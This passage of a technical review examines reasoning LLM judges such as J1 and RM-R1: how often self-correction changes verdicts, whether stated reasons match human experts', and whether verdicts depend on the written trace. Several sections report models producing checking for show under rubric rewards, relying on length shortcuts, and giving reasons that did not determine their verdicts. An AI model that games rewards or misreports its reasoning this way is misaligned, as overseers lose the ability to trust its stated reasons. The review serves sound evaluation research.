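Chan, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a different judge, also called J1, in *J1: Exploring Simple Test-Time Scaling for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They first fine-tuned a 7B model on judgments rich in reflection and then applied reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning alone, extra reasoning at test time helped little. The benefit appeared mainly during reinforcement learning. So imitating reflective text was not enough to make longer reasoning useful, though the extra accuracy may not have come from the judge reversing itself.

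Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, built a second look into NVIDIA's Branch-and-Rethink reward model by splitting each judgment into two turns. In the first, the model picks a few criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, from a fixed list of nine and notes possible problems in each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers with those problems in mind and gives a verdict. They trained it with a method like GRPO, penalizing wrong verdicts and, much more heavily, departures from the two-turn format.

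The 8B version averages 82.6 over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, and the 14B version 84.2, compared with 81.2 for the 32B RM-R1 built on Qwen-2.5. The new judges started from the more recent Qwen3 and had different training data, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the second look. The ablations are better evidence. The 14B judge's average fell to 81.7 without the second turn, and to 82.5 when the second turn asked only for a general re-evaluation and the judge chose no criteria beforehand. A second look therefore seems to help most when the judge already has particular points to check. All three reduced versions of the 8B judge, including one that did everything in a single turn, also scored lower than the full one, between 80.0 and 81.6.

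Jiao and colleagues think the judge without a second turn gives too much weight to small flaws. If so, the second turn corrects this error. But the full model's first turn ends without a verdict, so the second turn has none to reverse, and the improvement may just reflect a more careful reading. Making the judge choose an answer after the first turn would show how often the second turn changes its choice.

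Jiao and colleagues trained 14B versions with one, two, three and four turns, and accuracy peaked at two turns on all three benchmarks. They suspect that repeated checking leads the judge to invent subtle errors. This would change some correct verdicts to wrong ones, but they don't count how often that happens. The decline after two turns is compatible with RM-R1's improvement with longer limits, since a judge with a long limit may stop early, while a judge with four turns has to keep re-examining.

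When Jiao and colleagues removed the format penalty, the model learned to skip the reasoning and output only the verdict. The reward for correct verdicts was not enough to keep the model rethinking its judgments, apparently because the accuracy gain from rethinking was too small or took too long to appear.

### How often reasoning models reverse themselves

Counts of self-correction are missing for judges but available for reasoning models that solve mathematical problems. Kang and colleagues examined 3,427 traces from each of eight models, including DeepSeek-R1, marked every candidate answer in each trace, and compared it with the next. The answer stayed the same in more than 90% of comparisons, and for most models it changed from wrong to right in under 2%. The reasoning after the first candidate answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

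The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where the first answer comes only after the model has used most of its tokens. A judge with the same habit would mostly recheck pairs it had already judged correctly.

Reflective traces can still be useful as training data. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on correct traces that were cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Models trained on traces with six answers were about 4 points more accurate than models trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. Training could likewise improve a judge's first verdict while filling its traces with rechecking that doesn't change the verdict.

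d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy instead of changes of answer. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, and the smallest also on cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o, which labelled over a million traces, found a shift in about 6.3% of them, and shifts did not become more common with training. On mathematics, the 7B Qwen model was right in 28% of traces with a shift and 66% of those without.

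Hard problems lead to both changes of strategy and wrong answers, so the link between the two doesn't mean that changing strategy does harm. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro allowed for differences between problems, the 1.5B model's gap on mathematics shrank from 18 points to 8. The remaining gap may arise because a model changes strategy mainly when an attempt is already going badly.

They also forced the issue by running each problem again with an added instruction to reconsider. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers going from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Those totals look strongly favourable, but there were about twice as many wrong answers to begin with. Reconsidering fixed about 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of the right ones. A judge that started at 70% and had the same two rates would end at 61%. (This is only an illustration.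 A solver that abandons a wrong answer still has to find the right one, whereas a pairwise judge has only one other verdict to choose.)

The crossword results resemble those of the invented judge Y. When the model reconsidered its answers, it corrected 5,380 wrong ones but changed 5,004 right ones to wrong, so one result in eight changed and accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. The gains were larger on the answers the model had been least certain about, which suggests that a judge should reconsider only the verdicts it doubts.

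### Recovery from inserted errors

Counting natural corrections doesn't show what a model does when its reasoning definitely contains a mistake. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted mistakes deliberately. They took correct traces from nine reasoning models, cut each at five points, altered the text there and let the same model continue eight times. The alterations included a wrong reasoning step, an invented mathematical fact and the opening of an unrelated line of thought. A trace counted as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

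The models recovered almost every time, except the smallest (1.5 billion parameters), which recovered less often. In one example, the inserted text made a false claim about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model continued "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the equation in the problem. The two strongest models recovered more than 99% of the time even after five wrong steps, inserted one at a time with reasoning in between.

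Models expressed doubt more often right after a trace was altered, then returned to their normal rate within about five sentences. In unaltered traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the start of a trace, that share fell to about 8% in the continuation. Accuracy also dropped more consistently than after any other alteration, even though the paraphrase kept the meaning. The researchers conclude that doubt is an important way for models to recover. But early paraphrasing also made most models' traces about 60% shorter, so the models may have been less accurate because they reasoned less.

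On logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after an alteration raised recovery from an early unrelated passage by 20.5 points, but raised recovery from a wrong step by less than one point. The models already recovered from nearly all wrong steps, which left little room for improvement.

These results show that reasoning models can correct an error in their own reasoning, which counting the word "wait" could not establish. But they probably overestimate how well a judge would correct its own mistakes, because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, and a different model wrote the wrong steps. A judge's own mistakes often come from something it doesn't know or has misread, and it will probably make the same mistake when it checks. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with swapped reference answers, judges applied their own wrong answers about as reliably as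 correct ones.

The same models are also good at finding mistakes in text they're given, which is closer to rechecking a candidate. In one test, models had to find the first wrong step in a multistep arithmetic solution. QwQ-32B succeeded 90% of the time, while GPT-4, which doesn't reason at length, succeeded 44% of the time. A judge could therefore be excellent at catching candidates' errors but seldom catch its own.

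### Correction as a learned style

A judge may write "wait" because the word appeared in its training data. Kou and colleagues studied how training changed open models' use of the word. In 18 cases, the model hardly ever used it before reinforcement learning. Accuracy on mathematics then rose by a median of 43 points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18. By contrast, when developers fine-tuned such models on reasoning traces, 13 of 14 began using it.

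One of these fine-tuned models, DeepSeek's 32B distilled version of Qwen, became the RM-R1 judge with the short prompt. Before it was trained to judge, it already wrote "wait" about three times per 1,000 tokens when solving mathematical problems. A model can also stop using the word without becoming less accurate. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "wait" often and then trained it with GRPO. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 78%, and it stopped writing "wait" entirely.

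A model may already use "wait" before reinforcement learning, but the word can still be a response to a real error. In another test, Kou and colleagues gave a model either correct steps or the same steps with an arithmetic error. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 74% of cases with an error and 25% of cases without one, up from 47% and 20% before training. It had become better at telling errors from correct steps, but it also raised more false alarms. If one step in ten were wrong, only about a quarter of the trained model's uses of "wait" would follow a real error.

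*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) likewise found that adding "Wait," after faulty reasoning helped only when the model went on to reflect explicitly. In those cases, models did about as well as when the prompt admitted a mistake. Otherwise, they did no better than without the word. Some of this difference may arise because obvious mistakes are easier both to mention and to fix. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that inserting a trained model's words where that model would use them improved performance, but adding reflective words by fixed rules did not reproduce the improvement.

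Rewards can also encourage the appearance of checking. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, studied models trained to solve mathematical problems. Part of the reward came from an LLM judge that scored the whole solution against a rubric. Such scores reward visible rechecking, whether or not it improves the answer. On a set of competition problems, the number of self-correction phrases per solution rose from 0.9 before training to 25.4 after. The trained model went round in loops in 48% of its solutions, and 24% of these were right, compared with 53% of the rest.

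The untrained model looped more often, in 57% of its solutions, so the rubric reward didn't create the looping. The reward is more likely to explain the phrases. When Xie and colleagues tied each rubric score to a particular step, the phrases fell to 14.8 per solution, looping fell to 27% of solutions, and accuracy improved.

J1 and RM-R1 were not rewarded for looking careful, so training is less likely to have taught them to reconsider their reasoning for show, though they may have inherited the habit from the starting model. The recovery experiments make it likely that some of this reconsidering corrects real mistakes, at least on problems within the judge's ability. In mathematics, such corrections add only a few points, and a judge that is usually right the first time has less to gain and more to lose from changing its verdict.

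## When the verdict is right, are the stated reasons right?

On HelpSteer3, judges trained by reinforcement learning gave reasons that didn't match those of human experts for between 33% and 59% of their right verdicts, depending on the judge and the method of comparison. It is harder to establish how many of those reasons were bad, because a reason can be good even if no expert wrote it down.

### Why a two-way choice hides bad reasons

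Suppose a judge reasons soundly on 60 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 40. It gets all 60 right, plus about 20 of the guesses. Its accuracy is then about 80%, but about a quarter of its correct verdicts were guesses.

Half of all guesses between two answers are wrong, so this judge has one lucky verdict for every wrong one. If its accuracy is $a$, the lucky share of its right verdicts is

$$\frac{1-a}{a}$$

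The share of right verdicts that are lucky guesses is 11% at an accuracy of 90%, and 54% at 65%. In mathematics, if a guess is right once in 100 attempts, the 40 guesses add an average of 0.4 right answers, so under 1% of the right answers are lucky.

Real judges can use a shortcut instead of guessing at random. If this one picks the longer answer whenever it has no sound reason, and the longer answer is better in 28 of those 40 pairs, its accuracy rises to 88%. The share of its right verdicts that lack a sound reason also rises, from 25% to 32%. A shortcut that works well therefore raises both figures.

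### How often the reasons don't match

Wang and colleagues, the source of the earlier French Revolution example, measured the problem on HelpSteer3, where annotators had explained their preferences. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's critique, the short explanation that comes with its verdict, with the human critiques. In the table below, the second-to-last column gives the result of applying the formula above to each judge's accuracy, and the last column gives the share of right verdicts with a flawed critique.

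| Judge | Accuracy | Lucky share if all mistakes were guesses | Measured share with flawed critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 7B (DeepSeek version) | 65.0% | 54% | 44.24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 24% | 33.62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 22% | 26.10% |

Guessing would produce a higher rate of flawed critiques than the one measured for RM-R1, so some of its wrong verdicts must have another cause, such as a consistent error or a debatable label. The two larger models have more flawed critiques than guessing would produce. They may use shortcuts that usually work or give good reasons that the annotators left out.

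"Flawed" here covers both false statements and true but minor complaints that miss the main problem. The comparison extracts the decisive points from the judge's critique and the human critique and computes an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's points that match a human point with the share of human points that the judge found. If the human critique names a fatal error, that error is the only human point that counts. If a judge names that error and two other decisive points, one of its three points matches and it has found the only human point, so its F1 is exactly 0.5. When Wang and colleagues use the score in training, a critique must score above 0.5 to pass. If they used the same threshold in the measurement, this judge's critique would count as flawed even if all three points were true.

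On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the same models almost never reached a right answer through invalid working. This fits the argument about the number of possible answers, but part of the contrast could come from the method. Here Gemini compared the working with a reference solution instead of matching decisive points, and two valid solutions to a problem may resemble each other more than two sensible critiques do.

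To check the comparison, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. When Gemini matched the critiques' decisive points against those in human critiques, it agreed with 45 of the labels. When it assessed the critiques directly, without the human ones, it agreed with 36. GPT-5-mini, also without the human critiques, agreed with 24, which is no better than chance. Even a capable model can apparently mistake a plausible critique for a correct one when it has nothing to compare it with.

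This small check is the best evidence that a mismatch usually indicates a bad critique, because the hand labels measure correctness, not similarity. But with only 49 samples, the true agreement could be from about 80% to 97%. The labellers may also have read the human critiques first, which would make agreement with those critiques more likely.

### Similar accuracy, different reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem with a different standard. For each HelpSteer3 pair, Gemini 3 Pro merged the annotators' comments into one reference explanation. It then identified the decisive factors in the reference and checked whether the judge's explanation named them. Vague statements such as "A is more detailed" didn't count. The last column gives the share of right verdicts whose explanations failed this check.

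| Judge | Accuracy | Right verdicts with mismatched reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| RM-R1 on DeepSeek's model, 32B | 73.2% | 50.7% |
| RM-R1 on Qwen-2.5, 32B | 75.1% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |

The first three are judges trained by reinforcement learning, and the rest are prompted models. All seven are within about five points of each other in accuracy, but their rates of mismatched reasons differ by a factor of ten. At Reward Reasoning Model's accuracy, guessing would produce a rate of about 34%, so guessing alone can't explain its rate of 59%.

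The RM-R1 judge built on DeepSeek's model gives mismatched reasons far more often than the one built on Qwen-2.5, though their accuracy is similar. The DeepSeek-based judge's short prompt doesn't ask for criteria, so instructions to write criteria may improve the stated reasons more than the verdict. However, the starting models also differ, so the prompt may not be the cause.

Lai and colleagues conclude that versions of models that reason at length do better on this measure than ordinary versions. That holds for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen3 model, but not for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose rate rises from 24.9% without extended reasoning to 29.5% with it.

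Gemini 3 Pro's own 5.6% is hard to trust, because the same model wrote the references and did the grading. A check on 53 right verdicts by Qwen3-14B gives the other figures some support, since Gemini's grades agreed closely with people's (an F1 of 0.90). Lai and colleagues also report results on RewardBench 2 and on human preferences from PPE. These datasets contain no human explanations to merge, so Gemini was given the label and wrote a justification for it. A mismatch therefore means only that the judge argued differently from Gemini.

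*R-Align* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro is right for the wrong reasons at a rate of 12.4%, while Wang and colleagues measured 26.10% on the same dataset. The rates probably differ because their F1 score penalizes additional reasons, while the check in *R-Align* mainly tests whether the judge found the decisive ones. Such rates depend on the standard used, so they are useful only for comparing judges measured the same way.

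The differences between judges may still matter in practice. Lai and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, one with rewards from Reward Reasoning Model and the other with rewards from Qwen3-14B. The two judges are almost equally accurate, and both copies earned steadily higher rewards. On outside tests, however, the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the other got much worse. This is only one pair of judges, and they differ in more than their stated reasons.

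### Rationale consistency

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, gives partial credit to an explanation that includes some of the experts' reasons, whereas the measurements above count each explanation as either right or wrong.

The researchers took 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, 250 each from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the annotators' comments on each pair into separate points, dropped vague or contradictory ones and merged duplicates. The researchers kept only pairs with three to seven points, with an average of 4.37.

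The judge lists its reasons in order of importance before giving a verdict. During evaluation, every judge must list the same number of reasons, for example five, so that a longer list brings no advantage. Another model then compares the judge's list with the human list and gives each pair of reasons a score $s_{ij}$ from 0 to 1, where $i$ is a human reason and $j$ one of the judge's. A judge's reason scores 1 if it identifies the same problem as the human reason with the same evidence. It might score 0.25 if it only touches on the problem, and it scores 0 if it is too vague to locate the problem.

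Each reason can be part of only one match, so a broad statement can't earn credit for several human reasons. Among all permitted sets of matches $\pi$, the method picks the one with the highest total:

$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}$$

Rationale consistency is this total divided by the number of human reasons $|R_h|$, averaged over $N$ pairs:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|}$$

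One of the paper's examples shows how much two judges' reasons can differ when their verdicts agree. A user asked for "powerful ads for Tips", with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and added "count limit 100". Answer A had four short ads with hashtags but never named Tips. Answer B had three labelled options that named Tips, under a heading that gave their length as fewer than 100 characters each.

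The experts preferred B and gave four reasons:

- A leaves out the product name.
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit the format.
- A exceeds 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Both o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose B. o3-mini's reasons included that B states its character limit and A doesn't, that B's emoji add appeal, and that B labels its options clearly. None of these matches a human reason, so its score is 0 out of 4. o3 gave three of the four human reasons: A breaks the limit, A never names Tips, and B omits the wording about playing in advance. It missed only the one about hashtags, so its score is 75%.

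o3-mini's remark about the heading is true, but it took B's claim about length at face value, when the useful check was to count. A's first ad has 119 characters with its hashtags and 95 without them. The human reason also depends on an interpretation, however. The user never specified characters, and if the limit was 100 words, both answers comply.

The best scores among 19 prompted models were only about 0.4. Each pair had an average of 4.37 human reasons, so this is equivalent to fully matching fewer than two of them. Models with similar accuracy also got different scores. o3-mini's score was almost 50% lower than o3's, and Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Gemini 3 Pro.

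The score covers only the list of reasons, not the longer reasoning that models such as o3 produce beforehand. A judge could notice a problem while reasoning and leave it off the list, or write the list after deciding on a verdict.

### How reliable the scores are

The results hardly depend on which model does the matching. When the researchers replaced Qwen3-Plus with DeepSeek-R1, the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated ($R^2$ = 0.983). They also inspected 93 of the lists GPT-5 extracted and found that the lists represented the annotators' comments faithfully.

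A further test used 207 pairs of creative texts with reasons from a different group of annotators. The researchers started with 350 pairs and removed those on which annotators disagreed. Models ranked in much the same order as on HelpSteer3, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. The ranking therefore carries over to clear cases in another field, but the test does not show whether it carries over to the contested cases that are common in creative writing.

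These checks make it likely that another team using the same method would get similar scores. They don't show that a low score means bad reasoning, because two matching models can agree perfectly about what is missing from a list without either evaluating whether the judge's other reasons were good.

In the experiments, some models often picked the answer experts prefer without giving the experts' reasons. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", a phrase that in AI safety usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals during training so that they won't change it. The experiments didn't test for hidden goals or pretence.

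### Good reasons that no expert listed

One pair of answers in the paper's appendix shows that a judge can make valid observations and still score poorly. The task was to write a list of moves for a fighting-game character named Valencia. The experts faulted answer B for getting the name of the setting wrong, for inconsistent formatting and for omitting a section on unique abilities. A judge trained only on verdicts scored 0, even though it correctly pointed out that B misspells "Valencia" as "Valcia" and noted that A includes all the required sections, which is close to the experts' third point.

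How the lists were built makes such cases more likely. GPT-5 was told to keep only problems, so if a judge explains what the better answer does well, its reasons may not match anything on the list. The lists also pool comments from several annotators, any one of whom may have missed some of the problems. This makes the top score of 0.4 hard to interpret. If another expert would also recover only 40% of a pooled list, the best models are already at human level. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but HelpSteer3 has at least three annotators per pair, so each annotator's reasons could be scored against the others'.

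The experts' reasons can be debatable too. In another pair, a user insisted that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted that Margaret Thatcher hypnotized him. One answer suggested that the user meant Geoffrey Howe, who may have called himself "mesmerized" metaphorically, and explained that this was not a claim of hypnosis. The experts criticized this answer for not directly refuting the user's claim. A judge could reasonably disagree with that criticism, but doing so would lower the judge's score.

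Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning can support the same verdict, but consider this a small problem in practice because the strongest models rarely fail their check. This suggests that most pairs have a decisive reason that capable judges agree on. The low failure rates of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are better evidence for this than Gemini's, since neither model wrote the references. The top rationale consistency of 0.4 is compatible with such agreement, because a judge can find the decisive reason and miss most of the others. Some of the weaker judges' mismatched reasons could still be good.

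### Checking reasons against the answers themselves

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, reject human explanations as the standard because a good reason may differ from the human one, and an explanation may resemble the human one but rely on false claims. They instead assess soundness (whether the judge's claims about the answers are true and its inferences follow), coverage (whether it addresses the important differences), and decision support (whether its findings are enough to support the verdict).

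In one of their examples, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gives about 6.62 hours. Answer B makes a unit conversion error and gives about five minutes. Qwen3-8B judged the pair several times, and two of the judgments that chose A give different reasons. One identifies the conversion error. The other calls B's five minutes "factually correct" and chooses A because A uses the usual rounded value for the speed of light.

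| Judgment | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the error | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accepts the wrong result | 0.232 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

No human explanation is needed here to see that the second judgment is right for a bad reason. Internal consistency doesn't guarantee that the reasons are right. The judgment gets a perfect score for decision support because its findings and verdict both favour A, but one of those findings is false.

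Sun and colleagues tested the scores by altering 2,000 judgments in known ways. The combined score was fairly good at detecting invented evidence, falling in 89.5% of cases when they replaced real evidence with invented details. It was weaker at detecting omissions, falling in 67.4% of cases when they removed important points. It also fell in 16.5% to 20.5% of cases when they only added true, harmless remarks.

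Coverage is the weakest part because it depends on a model's selection of the important differences. Sun and colleagues compared model-written lists of these differences with human annotations on 500 pairs. GPT-4o listed 30% of the issues that humans had identified, and 42% of the issues it listed matched a human one. For GPT-4o-mini, the model they used, the figures were 29% and 32%. Dropping human explanations from the scoring therefore replaces the annotators' selection of which reasons matter with a model's, and the two overlap only in part.

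As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, none of these scores shows what led to the verdict. o3 may have counted the characters in the ads and rejected A because of the count, or it may have chosen B for its layout and counted afterwards to justify the choice. Either way, it would list the same reasons and get the same score of 3 out of 4.

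## Does the verdict depend on the written reasoning?

A judge can give true reasons that an expert would also give, even if those reasons didn't determine its verdict. To test this, a researcher has to change something and see whether the verdict changes. J1 and RM-R1 appear to have no published tests of this kind. The nearest evidence comes from models trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems, from prompted judges, and from one model that doesn't write from left to right.

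### How to test for dependence

In the invented trace about ibuprofen and warfarin, the judge wrote that Answer A suggests an alternative, that Answer B misspells ibuprofen, and that A is better.

The simplest test is to cut the trace short, here after the first sentence, and make the judge give its verdict. If it already chooses A, it didn't need the remark about spelling. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) applied this test to reasoning models. With only the first half of their traces, the models still solved about 75% of the problems they had originally solved, and with the first three-quarters, more than 90%. Such figures would mean less for a pairwise judge, because a guess between two responses matches the final verdict half the time. If the judge had settled on a verdict for only half of the pairs by that stage and guessed on the rest, its early verdicts would still match its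 final ones 75% of the time.

Another test keeps the trace at full length but corrupts its content, for instance by crediting B with the alternative and A with the misspelling. The judge must then give its verdict immediately, because if it can keep writing, it may correct the error, as the reasoning models did in von Recum and colleagues' experiments. An unchanged verdict would then be weak evidence about whether the trace matters. A changed verdict is also ambiguous, because the false sentence is new information, and the judge might follow it as it might follow a misleading note in the prompt, even if it doesn't normally rely on its own reasons.

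Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, make this objection to both cutting and corrupting traces. They keep every step, shuffle the order, and measure how much the probability of the original answer falls. This suits mathematics, where each step builds on the one before. But a judge's trace is often a list of separate observations, and shuffling those could leave the verdict unchanged even if it depended on every one of them.

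A researcher can also set the verdict in advance and have the judge supply the reasons. If the judge has to start with "Answer B is better" and then makes a plausible case for B, it can rationalise. A plausible trace is then weaker evidence of how the judge reached its verdict, though the test doesn't prove that the judge rationalises when it is free to choose.

Finally, researchers can alter the model's activations (the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next) without changing the text. They run the judge on two versions of an item, copy the activations at one layer from one run into the other, and check whether the verdict changes. This helps locate where in the network the verdict forms.

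### What reinforcement learning did to problem solvers

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the cut-short test into a score, which they call causal importance. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first $k$ tokens of the trace, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens. The score is the average difference between the two:

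$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS stands for Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and largest when one is 0 and the other is 1. A score near zero means the model was about as sure of its answer before writing the trace as after it.

A second score, sufficiency, measures whether another reader could follow the reasoning. The researchers delete every mention of the answer from the trace. GPT-4o-mini then works out an answer twice, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question. The trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because a trace can skip steps and still pass.

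Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle from ReasoningGym, including small sudokus, letter counting, geometry and matrix manipulation. The reward depended only on the final answer, apart from any format requirements. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In matrix manipulation, accuracy could improve while the trace shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate matrices. The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same tasks, and its trace on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up as just "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the prompt.

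To check whether such traces were dispensable, they also trained the Qwen model to answer with no reasoning at all. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the model without reasoning did about 5 points better on average. Where at least one score ended high, the model with reasoning was 18 points ahead. This is good support for the scores, because a different method led to the same conclusion about which traces mattered.

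Reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened the link between the trace and the answer. Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest problems in MATH, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Training probably strengthens the link when the model has to work through the problem to succeed, and lets it weaken when there is a shortcut.

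Tasks with low scores before training seldom recovered. For eight of these tasks, the researchers first trained the model to imitate worked solutions from o3-mini and then applied reinforcement learning. Causal importance ended at about 0.4 with 64 solutions and about 0.05 with none. Adding either score to the reward also raised both scores, while accuracy stayed about the same.

### How far this carries over to judges

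These models were solving puzzles, and Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues preferred tasks with many possible answers to tasks with two. Suppose a pairwise judge gives each answer a 50% chance until the last token of its trace and then becomes certain. Its causal importance is only 31% of the maximum, while a solver that starts with almost no idea of the answer can come close to the maximum. A score of 0.1 would therefore count less against a judge than against a solver. The 50-point rule also can't apply as it stands, because a judge that starts at chance can't gain more than 50 points.

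The underlying worry still applies to judges. A judge can earn its reward without help from the trace by using one of many shortcuts, such as length or formatting. J1's training raised the smaller Llama model's average by less than 14 points, and among the solvers, modest gains often came with falling scores.

Imitating worked solutions helped the solvers, so RM-R1's imitation stage might protect it too. But o3-mini had to demonstrate those solutions step by step, whereas in some of the traces that RM-R1 imitated, o3 was justifying a verdict it had been given.

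Chen and colleagues also trained a version of RM-R1 to give verdicts directly, which is a rough counterpart to training without reasoning. It nearly matched the full judge on RewardBench but not on RM-Bench or RMB, where reasoning helped more. Because this compares two separately trained models, it can't show whether the finished RM-R1's verdict on any given pair depends on the trace it writes.

Results for prompted judges are also mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained themselves before deciding with the same judges told to give only a verdict. Without explanations, their verdicts mostly became less consistent, but on difficult comparisons a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly. This suggests that only some judges need to write before deciding, although removing the whole explanation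 is a crude intervention and a consistent judge can still be wrong.

### Where a verdict forms inside the network

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, altered the activations of 41 open-weight judges. They ran each judge on a pair of answers, then on the same pair with the answers swapped. They then reran the original order, replacing the activations at one layer, at the position just before the verdict, with those from the swapped run.

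If the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, its verdict is A in one run and B in the other. Copying activations from one run into the other should therefore flip the verdict if those activations already encode the decision. Mukherjee and Sitaram tried this at ten depths with 8 to 12 pairs per judge, and recorded the shallowest depth at which the verdict flipped on most pairs.

The median depth was 0.58 of the way through the layers, or about layer 23 in a 40-layer model. The verdict could first be read directly from a layer at a median depth of 0.91. The middle layers apparently hold the decisive information in a form that later layers can use but a simple readout can't recover. The 0.58 figure is approximate because there were so few depths and pairs, and it leaves out two judges whose verdicts never flipped on a majority of pairs. When judges scored single answers against a rubric,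 the decision formed later, at 0.9 to 1.0.

The 0.58 figure is a depth within the computation of a single token, not a position in the written reasoning. These judges almost certainly wrote no reasoning first, because Mukherjee and Sitaram took the verdict from the probabilities of the possible verdict words, in one pass through the network per item, although they never state outright that there was no trace. An appendix table lists a value of about 0.80 for "CoT pre-commit", which sounds like commitment before a chain of thought, but the paper doesn't explain how they measured it.

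The experiment therefore shows that a judge can reach a verdict without writing any reasons. A judge that does write reasons may also have a verdict available before it starts writing, but the experiment doesn't show whether the trace can still change that verdict.

Activations can also hold information that the verdict doesn't reflect. On LLMBar, a benchmark where the worse answer looks better on the surface, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. Biases that a trace may not mention partly explain this difference. For example, switching off a few components of the network reduced position bias by a third to a half.

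### Judges that rule against their own lists

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied prompted judges that check facts. Each judge receives a claim with evidence and labels it supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset's label is "conflicting", but a panel of three judges chose "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

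Xu gave four newer judges 150 claims labeled "conflicting". In one version of the test, the judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim. It then received the claim, the evidence and its own list in a fresh context, and gave a verdict. The table shows how often the judges ruled that a claim was simply supported or refuted, and how many of those rulings went against evidence on the judge's own list.

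| Judge | One-sided verdicts, no list | One-sided verdicts, with list | Of these, against own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 18.0% | 18 of 27 (67%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2% | 22.1% | 23 of 33 (70%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% | 38.9% | 27 of 58 (47%) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6% | 25.0% | 13 of 37 (35%) |

The judge had typically listed two pieces of opposing evidence, so it was more than a passing remark. But the lower percentages for the last two judges don't mean they reasoned better. In most of their one-sided rulings, they had listed no opposing evidence, so the verdict agreed with an incomplete list.

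The lists had some influence, since three of the four judges gave fewer one-sided verdicts with them. Much of GPT-5.6 Terra's change was a general shift towards answering "conflicting". It gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on the conflicting claims, but it also called 11 more claims conflicting when the evidence pointed one way.

A ruling against the list isn't always a mistake, either, because a judge may reasonably list a weak piece of evidence and then give it little weight. Xu's prompt prohibited this when the evidence was materially mixed, but whether it was mixed is debatable. Two people reviewed 20 of the claims and didn't agree on any that should count as conflicting. The rates are therefore better evidence that written reasons can fail to determine the verdict than of how often judges make mistakes.

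These judges also worked with extended reasoning off or minimal, and they received the list already written. A trained judge writes its verdict as a continuation of its trace, so the verdict may depend more on the trace.

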